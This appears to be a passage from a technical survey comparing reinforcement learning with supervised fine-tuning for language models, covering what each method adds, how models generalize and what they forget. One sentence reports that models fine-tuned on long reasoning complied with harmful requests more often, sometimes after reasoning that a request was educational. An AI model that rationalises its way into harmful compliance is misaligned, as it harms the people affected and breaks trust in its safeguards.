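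RL could also help a model solve harder problems by improving the skills they combine. Suppose a problem takes ten steps and the model gets each one right 30% of the time, so it solves the problem about six times in a million attempts. If RL on shorter problems raises the success rate per step to 90%, the model will solve the ten-step problem about 35% of the time, although it may never have sampled a complete solution during training.

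Most newer measurements still find that RL does little to expand the set of problems a model can solve. In *Steepest Paths First* (2026), RL raised pass@1 by 7.2 points, while pass@256 on harder mathematics problems stayed within 0.4 points of the starting model's. Both models used the same reasoning mode and token limit, which matters because the starting model solved far fewer problems without the reasoning mode. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 GSM8K problems that a small model got wrong before RL and right afterward. The starting model solved all 29 within 64 attempts. The paper accepts that longer RL can add modest reasoning gains.

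*What Broke & Why* (2026) reports a 2.1-point gain in pass@1 for Qwen3-14B and a fall in pass@64 from 0.667 to 0.633, and concludes that RL "does not expand" what a model can do. This is weak support for such a general claim, because it comes from one run and the fall in pass@64 could reflect a single problem (19 solved out of 30 instead of 20).

*What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) is the broadest comparison, covering 20 released RL models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. Yang divided each change in pass@1 into three parts: finishing within the token limit, being right more often after finishing, and solving problems that the starting model got wrong in all eight attempts. At limits of 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, 82% of the change came from finishing within the limit. With enough tokens, most of the gain came from being right more often. Newly solved problems added at most 2.1 points on any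 of four test sets.

A model that solves a problem 5% of the time will fail eight times in a row 66% of the time, so eight failures don't prove that a model can't solve a problem. Yang therefore subtracted the reverse cases, in which only the starting model succeeded, and checked 144 physics problems that only the RL model had solved. About five remained after Yang resampled or read the answers. For ProRL v2, a model from the prolonged-training approach, the whole gain on physics at its training limit of 8,000 tokens came from finishing more answers. However, all 20 models started from models that already reasoned at length, most of them through distillation, which may have left less to discover through RL.

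Developers can also extend the starting model's coverage during RL. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) supplies a few teacher solutions for problems just beyond the model's reach, where all its own attempts would fail. Zhao and colleagues think RL often improves behavior that a model can already reach, but that strong guidance can make new reasoning paths reachable. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) still treats it as an open question whether RL gives models new abilities.

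### Zero probability and probability too small to sample

Part of the dispute comes from the phrase "the model can solve it". A language model gives every string some positive probability, so with enough attempts it would solve any problem that has a written solution. Yue and colleagues point out that even choosing tokens at random would eventually succeed. Whether RL goes beyond the starting model can therefore be judged only for a particular number of attempts, as in Li and Liu's accessible support. Probabilities of exactly zero occur in simplified examples, such as the perfect imitator that could never learn answer D.

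In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) measured how much sampling a rare behavior requires. They trained small models from scratch on 9 million text games, so they knew how often the data showed each behavior. In a typical game, a key opens a chest 80% of the time, but some chests open only with a hammer. After two failures with the key, switching to the hammer is usually the better choice. They varied how often the training games showed the switch at that point, then ran GRPO without a KL penalty.

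When the switch appeared in 1 of 23 such decisions, 9 of 10 runs with small groups of attempts learned it. When it appeared in 1 of 232 or fewer, none of 90 runs did. RL even cut the starting model's small probability of choosing the hammer by a quarter to a half, because it kept rewarding the key, which usually works.

But with four or eight times as much training, 15 of 20 runs learned the switch at the 1-in-232 level. The researchers estimate that with about 40 times the original amount of training, half the runs would learn a switch ten times rarer.

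The number of groups expected to contain at least one winning use of the hammer predicted which runs would succeed. A run with about 10 such groups had a one-in-ten chance of learning the switch, a run with 35 had an even chance, and a run with 80 had a nine-in-ten chance. The threshold of 35 is specific to these games and training settings, and it shifted with the learning rate, optimizer and model size.

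Larger groups can do worse on the same number of attempts because fewer groups succeed. At a success rate of 1%, 102,400 attempts give about 1,009 successful groups of 4, but only about 370 successful groups of 256, because many successes fall in the same group. In the experiment, 9 of 10 runs learned the switch with groups of 4, but only 1 of 10 did with groups of 256. When the runs with groups of 256 saw the same 400 problems eight times instead of once, all 10 learned it, since each repetition gave the model another chance to succeed.

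The models had nine rules like the one about the chest, and in most runs the model learned to switch tools on all of them or none. In one run, the model never tried the alternative tool on one of the rules during RL, yet its probability of switching tools on that rule rose by 93 percentage points. RL had reinforced a general habit of trying the other tool after a failure, so the model could apply it where it had never sampled a success.

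## What experiments find about generalization and forgetting

The tool-switching habit spread to an unpracticed rule, which is an example of generalization, or transfer to unfamiliar cases. Many researchers expect RL to produce more generalization than SFT and less forgetting, meaning the loss of abilities a model had before fine-tuning. In the experiments behind both expectations, the two methods usually differed in their loss functions, in the outputs the models learned from, and in the amount of output.

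### "SFT memorizes, RL generalizes"

*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai et al., 2025) compared the methods on a card game and a navigation task. In the card game, GeneralPoints, a model receives four cards and has to combine their values into an expression equal to 24, using each card once. Jacks, queens and kings all count as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. For example, (13 + 11) × 3 ÷ 3 solves the hand K, J, 3, 3 in the test, but the same expression equals 20 under the training rule. In the navigation task, V-IRL, the model finds its way through real-world streets, and the rule change replaces compass directions with left and right.

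RL improved results under both the old and new rules, while SFT improved them only under the old ones. The pattern was similar when the researchers changed the images instead of the rules. RL with a reward for correct final answers also made the models better at recognizing what was in the images.

However, RL's gains depended on SFT first stabilizing the format of the models' outputs. The experiment therefore compares more SFT with RL after SFT, and doesn't show that RL alone would have generalized.

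### When the prompt never changes

In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) reproduced SFT's failure and looked for its cause. They used the same card game and Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. Every Sokoban training prompt used the names up, down, left and right for the moves, while test prompts used new names, such as 1, 2, 3 and 4. After SFT on expert moves without reasoning, Qwen2.5-7B solved 98% of puzzles with the old names and none with the new ones.

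In a follow-up "fake" test, the prompt introduced the new names but the grader accepted only the old ones. The model solved 93% of these puzzles, so it could still play Sokoban but was ignoring the instructions. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct also ignored the instructions in the card game. When told that face cards counted as 5, it solved no hands under that rule but solved 68% in a fake test graded by the training rule.

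The loss can't prevent this. If the names never change, "answer *up*" and "answer with the prompt's word for up" predict the same tokens, so they have the same likelihood. The two-weight student that saw only the prompt (1, 1) had the same problem. Lin and colleagues removed the ambiguity by giving the moves random names in each example and defining them in the prompt. For the card game, they varied the values of the face cards.

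Varied prompts fixed the problem with renamed moves but didn't help with harder puzzles. For those, the researchers added worked reasoning to the example answers. The table gives success rates for Qwen on Sokoban and Llama on the card game. The figure for renamed moves is the average over three sets of names, and the harder puzzles have a larger grid and two boxes.

| Training | Sokoban, old names | Sokoban, new names | Sokoban, hard puzzles | Cards, faces count as 10 | Cards, faces count as 11–13 |
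|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, answers only | 98% | 0% | 19% | 71% | 0% |
| SFT, varied prompts | 91% | 88% | 9% | 82% | 6% |
| SFT, reasoning | 100% | 58% | 28% | 96% | 86% |
| SFT, both | 100% | 98% | 40% | 97% | 89% |
| RL after brief SFT | 90% | 67% | 10% | 92% | 76% |

All four SFT rows use the ordinary loss, so the differences among them come from the data. This is strong evidence that maximum likelihood does not inherently lead to memorization.

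The evidence comparing SFT with RL is weaker. In Sokoban, the reward was 1 for choosing the expert's move, so it gave RL little information beyond what was in the demonstrations. Lin and colleagues didn't report RL with varied prompts. The reasoning in their SFT data came from a Qwen3-8B model that they had trained with RL on the same task. As in the original study, RL needed SFT first, because the base models rarely earned any reward without it.

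The results don't fully explain why RL generalized at all. When every prompt has the same names, the reward can't distinguish the two rules any better than the likelihood can. RL may have generalized because it changed the model less, so the model kept more of its existing ability to follow instructions. Early in SFT, the models still used the new names, but they lost this ability as training continued. Penalizing movement away from the starting model during SFT helped somewhat, though less than varying the prompts. The RL models also wrote out their reasoning, which could have helped them apply the rule in the prompt.

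### Training length and data quality

Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, examined a more realistic case, in which models learn from long written solutions to mathematics problems. Their main dataset had 20,480 problems with reasoning written by Qwen3-32B, and they kept only solutions with correct final answers. Consistent with the usual finding, one pass over this data made Qwen3-14B-Base much better at mathematics but only slightly better at some coding and science tests, and worse at following instructions.

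When training continued for eight passes, performance on several of these other tests first fell and then rose above the starting level. Outputs became very long during the dip, often because the model kept exploring unproductive paths, and shortened as performance recovered. Researchers who stopped training during the dip would conclude that SFT doesn't generalize.

The data mattered at least as much. Ren and colleagues compared the main dataset with three others:

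| Training data for Qwen3-14B-Base | Mathematics (AIME 2024) | Coding (LiveCodeBench) | Science (GPQA Diamond) | Following instructions (IFEval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.7% | 37.5% | 44.1% | 64.2% |
| Mathematics with long reasoning | 66.0% | 55.1% | 63.3% | 68.9% |
| Same, with only the final summaries | 17.0% | 40.3% | 48.3% | 71.7% |
| NuminaMath solutions | 14.0% | 20.4% | 38.4% | 52.8% |
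| Countdown with long reasoning | 41.7% | 43.8% | 53.0% | 61.3% |

Training on the lower-quality NuminaMath solutions lowered all four scores. Long solutions to Countdown, the arithmetic game from the earlier experiments with RL-trained teachers, improved performance in both coding and science. Ren and colleagues suggest that the model learned procedures that are useful in many subjects, such as checking its work and backtracking. Weaker models given the same data gained little or got worse, and tended to copy the length of the reasoning more than its substance.

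Generalization also had a downside. After SFT on long reasoning, models complied with harmful requests more often, sometimes after reasoning that the request was for educational purposes. The increase was much smaller when the training examples didn't include the reasoning.

These experiments compare SFT with the base model. They show that SFT can generalize, but not that it generalizes as well as RL.

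### Matching the data

Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, compared SFT with RL directly. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 17,000 mathematics problems, then tested it on five mathematics benchmarks and twelve others, including science, planning and exams in Chinese. GRPO with eight outputs per problem and no KL penalty raised the average score from 42.7 to 50.9 on the mathematics benchmarks and from 33.8 to 43.8 on the other twelve.

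One version of SFT used outputs from Qwen3-14B, a stronger model, and the other used outputs from the model that had just been trained with RL. With one correct output per problem, both versions did about as well as RL on mathematics but worse on the other tests.

This comparison gives SFT much less data than RL, which trains on eight outputs per problem. The researchers therefore enlarged the SFT datasets in steps. One step matched the number of correct outputs that RL had sampled, which gave 39,623 examples and brought general reasoning close to RL's level. Another matched the total number of outputs by adding 98,641 incorrect ones, for about 138,000 in all. The table gives the average on the twelve general tests for the smallest and largest of these comparisons.

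| Source of SFT data | One correct output per problem | About 138,000 outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| RL-trained model | 38.7 | 43.7 |

With the full budget and the RL-trained model's outputs, SFT scored 43.7 and RL 43.8. When 10% of the training outputs came from Qwen3-14B instead, SFT reached 44.4. Hou and colleagues take this as evidence that SFT can generalize better than RL. But the results support a tie better than a win for SFT. Each average has a standard error of about 0.4, so the lead of 0.6 is only about one standard error of the difference. They also trained each model only once, and these standard errors don't include variation between training runs. On Qwen3-8B-Base, the best mixture scored 42.6 and RL 42.5.

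We can use the table to estimate how much each difference contributes to the original 8.9-point gap between RL and SFT on Qwen3-14B's outputs. Changing only the source of the data adds 3.8 points with the small dataset and 7.0 with the large one. Changing only the amount adds 1.8 points with Qwen3-14B's outputs and 5.0 with the RL-trained model's. Changing both closes 8.8 of the 8.9 points, which leaves almost nothing to attribute to the loss. Each change adds more when the other is also made, so neither accounts for a fixed share of the gap.

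The reward may still contribute substantially, because the best SFT data came from a model that RL had already improved. SFT transferred RL's gains to a fresh copy of the starting model, much as it matched RL-trained teachers in the earlier experiments. To find out whether SFT could have made those gains without RL, Hou and colleagues would have needed to run SFT on the same number of filtered outputs from the starting model. Their best recipe also takes more training than RL alone, since it requires a complete RL run before SFT can begin.

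Part of the gap may also reflect the format of answers more than reasoning. Two related tests, MMLU-Pro and MMLU-Pro+, account for about 72% of the 8.9-point gap. On MMLU-Pro, the RL-trained model scored 45.7%, while the SFT model, trained on one Qwen3-14B output per problem, scored 1.1%. Random guessing among the ten options would score about 10%, which suggests that the SFT model often failed to give its answer in the format the grader expected. This is still a failure to transfer, but a less interesting one than losing the ability to reason about science.

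### Which extra data helps

The additional outputs helped because they were new, not only because they made training longer. Three passes over the 39,623 correct outputs used nearly as much computation as one pass over all 138,000, but gave worse general reasoning. In a smaller comparison, Ren and colleagues found instead that repetition helped more. With the number of training steps and the batch size fixed, eight passes over 2,500 examples scored 59.9% on GPQA Diamond, compared with 46.8% for one pass over 20,000. Repetition may matter more while a student model still fits unfamiliar reasoning poorly, and variety more once it fits it well, but neither experiment tests this.

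The incorrect outputs helped even though SFT makes them more probable. Hou and colleagues asked two language models to check the reasoning in samples of these outputs, and the models judged it entirely or mostly correct in 91% and 82% of cases. Replacing about 10,000 incorrect outputs with new correct ones changed the average from 43.7 to 43.4. On these tests, an output with sound steps and a wrong final answer was therefore about as useful as a correct one.

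RL also selects its data in a way that ordinary SFT doesn't. GRPO learns only from problems where the sampled answers earn different rewards, so training concentrates on problems of intermediate difficulty. According to Hou and colleagues, *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (Lu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) traces part of RL's advantage in models that process images to this implicit filtering. One of Hou and colleagues' own results is consistent with this. General reasoning improved when they removed problems that the model never solved during RL from the SFT data, even though this left only about 10,000 examples.

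Hou and colleagues had a language model label the solution methods in each output, such as parity arguments or generating functions, to see what larger datasets add. They found 138 methods, many of them rare. One output per problem from the RL-trained model covered 101 of them, eight per problem covered 132, and the outputs sampled during RL covered 137. In a controlled test, they trained one model on the full range of methods and another on similar data without the rarest ones. On MMLU-Pro, the first model used the rarest methods correctly in 108 outputs, compared with 40 for the second.

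They also give a theoretical account for a one-layer transformer in which each question has $K$ correct answers, one for each method. After training, RL succeeds on new prompts for every method. SFT succeeds when the prompt calls for a method that makes up at least $1/\log K$ of the training answers, but it succeeds at most half the time when the method makes up less than $1/K$. With $K$ = 1,000, these thresholds are 14.5% and 0.1%, so at most six methods can reach the higher one.

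The result for RL assumes a favorable starting point, where all the correct answers are equally probable. A pretrained model almost never starts that way, and the most common correct answer then tends to become even more likely relative to the others, as in the analysis by Sinha and colleagues. The theorem is therefore a good reason to include rare methods in SFT data, but a weaker reason to expect RL to learn them all evenly.

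### Forgetting and distance from the starting model

A model can transfer its new skill well and still lose old ones. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and software tool use. They measured its performance on six unrelated benchmarks covering common sense, general knowledge, truthfulness, instruction following and coding. Since a model can avoid forgetting by learning very little, they trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs each method achieved between learning and forgetting.

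With RL, scores on the old benchmarks hardly changed as performance on the new task improved. Models trained with SFT reached similar scores on the new task but lost much more of their old abilities. The difference was largest in mathematics, where even small gains from SFT came with large losses. In the chemistry task, larger models with 7 and 14 billion parameters started with better general abilities but showed the same kind of trade-off with SFT.

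RL had no KL penalty in these experiments, so an explicit limit on drift from the starting model can't explain the difference. The SFT examples for mathematics came from DeepSeek-R1 and those for chemistry from GPT-4o, both very different from the 3-billion-parameter student. SFT and RL therefore differed in whose outputs they trained on, as in the experiments of Hou and colleagues.

To study the cause, Shenfeld and colleagues built a small task with handwritten digits. The network sees a digit and must output a digit of the same parity, so for a 4 the labels 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 are all correct. They first trained the network on this task and on recognizing pictures of clothing, using only 500 images of each. They then trained it further on the digits and measured how much it forgot about clothing. In one SFT version, the label was 0 for every even digit and 1 for every odd one. RL rewarded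 any label with the right parity.

Two solutions to this task can be equally accurate but differ greatly in their distance from the starting model. Suppose that for an even digit, the starting model gives each even label a probability of 0.18 and each odd label 0.02. One student gives 0.95 to label 0, 0.01 to each other even label and 0.002 to each odd label. Another gives 0.198 to each even label and 0.002 to each odd label. Both are right 99% of the time, but the forward KL from the starting model is 2.01 for the first student and 0.14 for the second.

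Across about 500 runs per method, this KL predicted how much a model would forget. A single quadratic curve fit both the SFT and RL runs with an $R^2$ of 0.96. Reverse KL did nearly as well, at 0.93, while measures of weight change reached only 0.34 to 0.58. In the language models, the $R^2$ for forward KL was 0.71, which is still strong but leaves more room for other causes. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the unexplained variation to noise in their estimates.

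The measurement uses only prompts from the new task, so a developer can monitor it without knowing which old abilities are at risk. However, Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that they can't explain how a larger shift on the new task damages old abilities.

A correlation could arise because a third factor causes both the shift and the forgetting, so the researchers ran a stronger test by changing the labels deliberately. They calculated the filtered model, which is the closest to the starting model of all those that are always correct. SFT on labels sampled from the filtered model caused less forgetting than RL did. SFT on an RL-trained model's outputs matched RL's trade-off between learning and forgetting. Maximum likelihood therefore doesn't have to cause more forgetting than RL. The amount of forgetting depends on how far the labels move the model from its starting point.

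The "razor" of the title is the claim that RL favors the successful policy closest to the starting model. For right-or-wrong rewards, Shenfeld and colleagues prove that policy gradients converge to this policy under certain conditions. Each update has to fit the model's own correct outputs almost completely, and the policies have to form an exponential family. They note that neural networks generally don't meet the second condition.

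The four-answer example suggests that the claim is roughly right but not exact. RL stays much closer to the starting model than imitation of an unusual teacher does, but it doesn't find the closest solution. The policy trained earlier with the unpenalized policy gradient to 99% accuracy has a reverse KL of 0.84 from the starting model, while the closest policy with the same accuracy has a KL of 0.64. SFT on a teacher that always answers D would lead to a KL of 3.0.

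### On-policy outputs or negative examples

RL's use of the model's own outputs and its negative weights on bad ones could each reduce forgetting. Shenfeld and colleagues report that Lai and colleagues (2025) also found less forgetting with RL but attributed it to the negative examples. To separate the two explanations, they compared four methods on the chemistry task:

| | Correct outputs only | Correct and incorrect outputs |
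|---|---|---|
| Model's own current outputs | REINFORCE with rewards of 1 and 0 | GRPO |
| Fixed outputs from other models | SFT | SimPO |

SimPO is a preference method similar to DPO but without a reference model. Here it was used to train the model to prefer the correct outputs in the SFT data to incorrect ones from an external model. The version of REINFORCE in the table amounts to SFT on the model's own correct answers, with new answers sampled throughout training.

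REINFORCE behaved much like GRPO, and SimPO much like SFT. At the same score on the new task, the two on-policy methods, REINFORCE and GRPO, had moved less in KL and kept more of the old abilities. For this task, the result suggests that on-policy outputs explain the difference better than negative examples do.

The comparison doesn't show that the outputs have to be fresh, because the two rows of the table also differ in whose outputs they use. All the offline data came from other models. Training on a fixed file of the starting model's own correct answers would have separated the two possibilities. The digit experiment suggests that such a file might be enough, since SFT on a fixed labeling close to the starting model caused even less forgetting than RL. The evidence against a role for negative examples is also limited to one task and one offline method. They might have more effect when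 they are the student's own mistakes, or with a different loss.

*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* offers a theoretical account based on the direction of the KL. In its simplest version, old and new behavior produce entirely different outputs, and the model gives the old behavior a total probability of $b$. If the training data contain only new behavior $p_{\text{new}}$, and $q_{\text{new}}$ is the model's version of it, the forward KL is

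$$\log\frac{1}{1-b} + D_{\text{KL}}(p_{\text{new}} \,\|\, q_{\text{new}})$$

The first term is 0.69 at $b = 0.5$ and is zero only at $b = 0$. Maximum likelihood therefore drives the old behavior to zero, even if the model already represents both behaviors perfectly. Minimizing reverse KL to a target with a share $a$ of old behavior instead gives $b = a$.

These two objectives have different targets, however. Forward KL to the same mixed target would also lead to $b = a$, so the contrast comes from what the target contains, not from the direction of the KL. The paper's analysis of replay confirms this by showing that if a fraction of the SFT examples shows old behavior, the best model keeps exactly that fraction. Reward-based training can also forget. One of the recent methods in the paper can lose the old behavior if the penalty holding it near the reference model is too weak.

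The theory comes close to describing a model that stops giving an old style of answer to the same prompts. It fits the forgetting in Shenfeld and colleagues' experiments less well, because the old tasks had different prompts, which never appeared in the SFT loss. Training on mathematics data can make old coding answers less likely only by changing parameters that the tasks share, and the mixture model leaves these parameters out.

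### A robot that learns to recover

*What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?* (Liu, Gao et al., 2025) makes the same comparison in robotics, where each action changes what the robot sees next. It studied OpenVLA, a 7-billion-parameter model that takes in camera images and written instructions and outputs movements. The task was to pick up an object in a simulator and place it on a plate. The SFT model trained on demonstrations from a motion-planning program. The RL model first trained on 140 demonstrations and then practiced with PPO, with a reward of 0.1 for holding the right object and 1 for placing it.

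The table gives each method's success rate, and in parentheses the percentage of its success under training conditions that it kept.

| Test condition | SFT | RL |
|---|---|---|
| As in training | 78.1% | 93.8% |
| Unfamiliar table | 71.9% (92%) | 84.4% (90%) |
| Strong change in textures | 55.7% (71%) | 63.0% (67%) |
| Unfamiliar object | 45.3% (58%) | 71.4% (76%) |
| Unfamiliar starting pose of the robot | 33.9% (43%) | 79.7% (85%) |
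| Object moved during the task | 28.6% (37%) | 74.5% (79%) |

RL scored higher in every row, but part of its lead already existed under training conditions. Under the two visual changes, SFT kept a slightly larger share of its original success rate. RL generalized better mainly to unfamiliar objects and, above all, when acting from unfamiliar positions. The RL model recovered from failed grasps and followed objects that had moved, while the SFT model often continued without adjusting.

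More demonstrations didn't close the gap. Liu and colleagues tried up to 64,000, but SFT stopped improving at about 16,000, both under training conditions and with unfamiliar objects and tables. In the language experiments, by contrast, a larger dataset helped considerably when it came from a suitable model. The motion planner's demonstrations kept following efficient, familiar paths, so adding more rarely showed how to recover from a mistake. During RL, the model made its own mistakes and therefore visited a wider range of positions.

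DAgger addresses this problem, and solving it doesn't necessarily require a reward. If the planner had taken over after the student's failed grasps, the SFT data could have included its corrections. Liu and colleagues did not test this, so their results can't separate the benefit of the reward from the benefit of training in situations the student creates.
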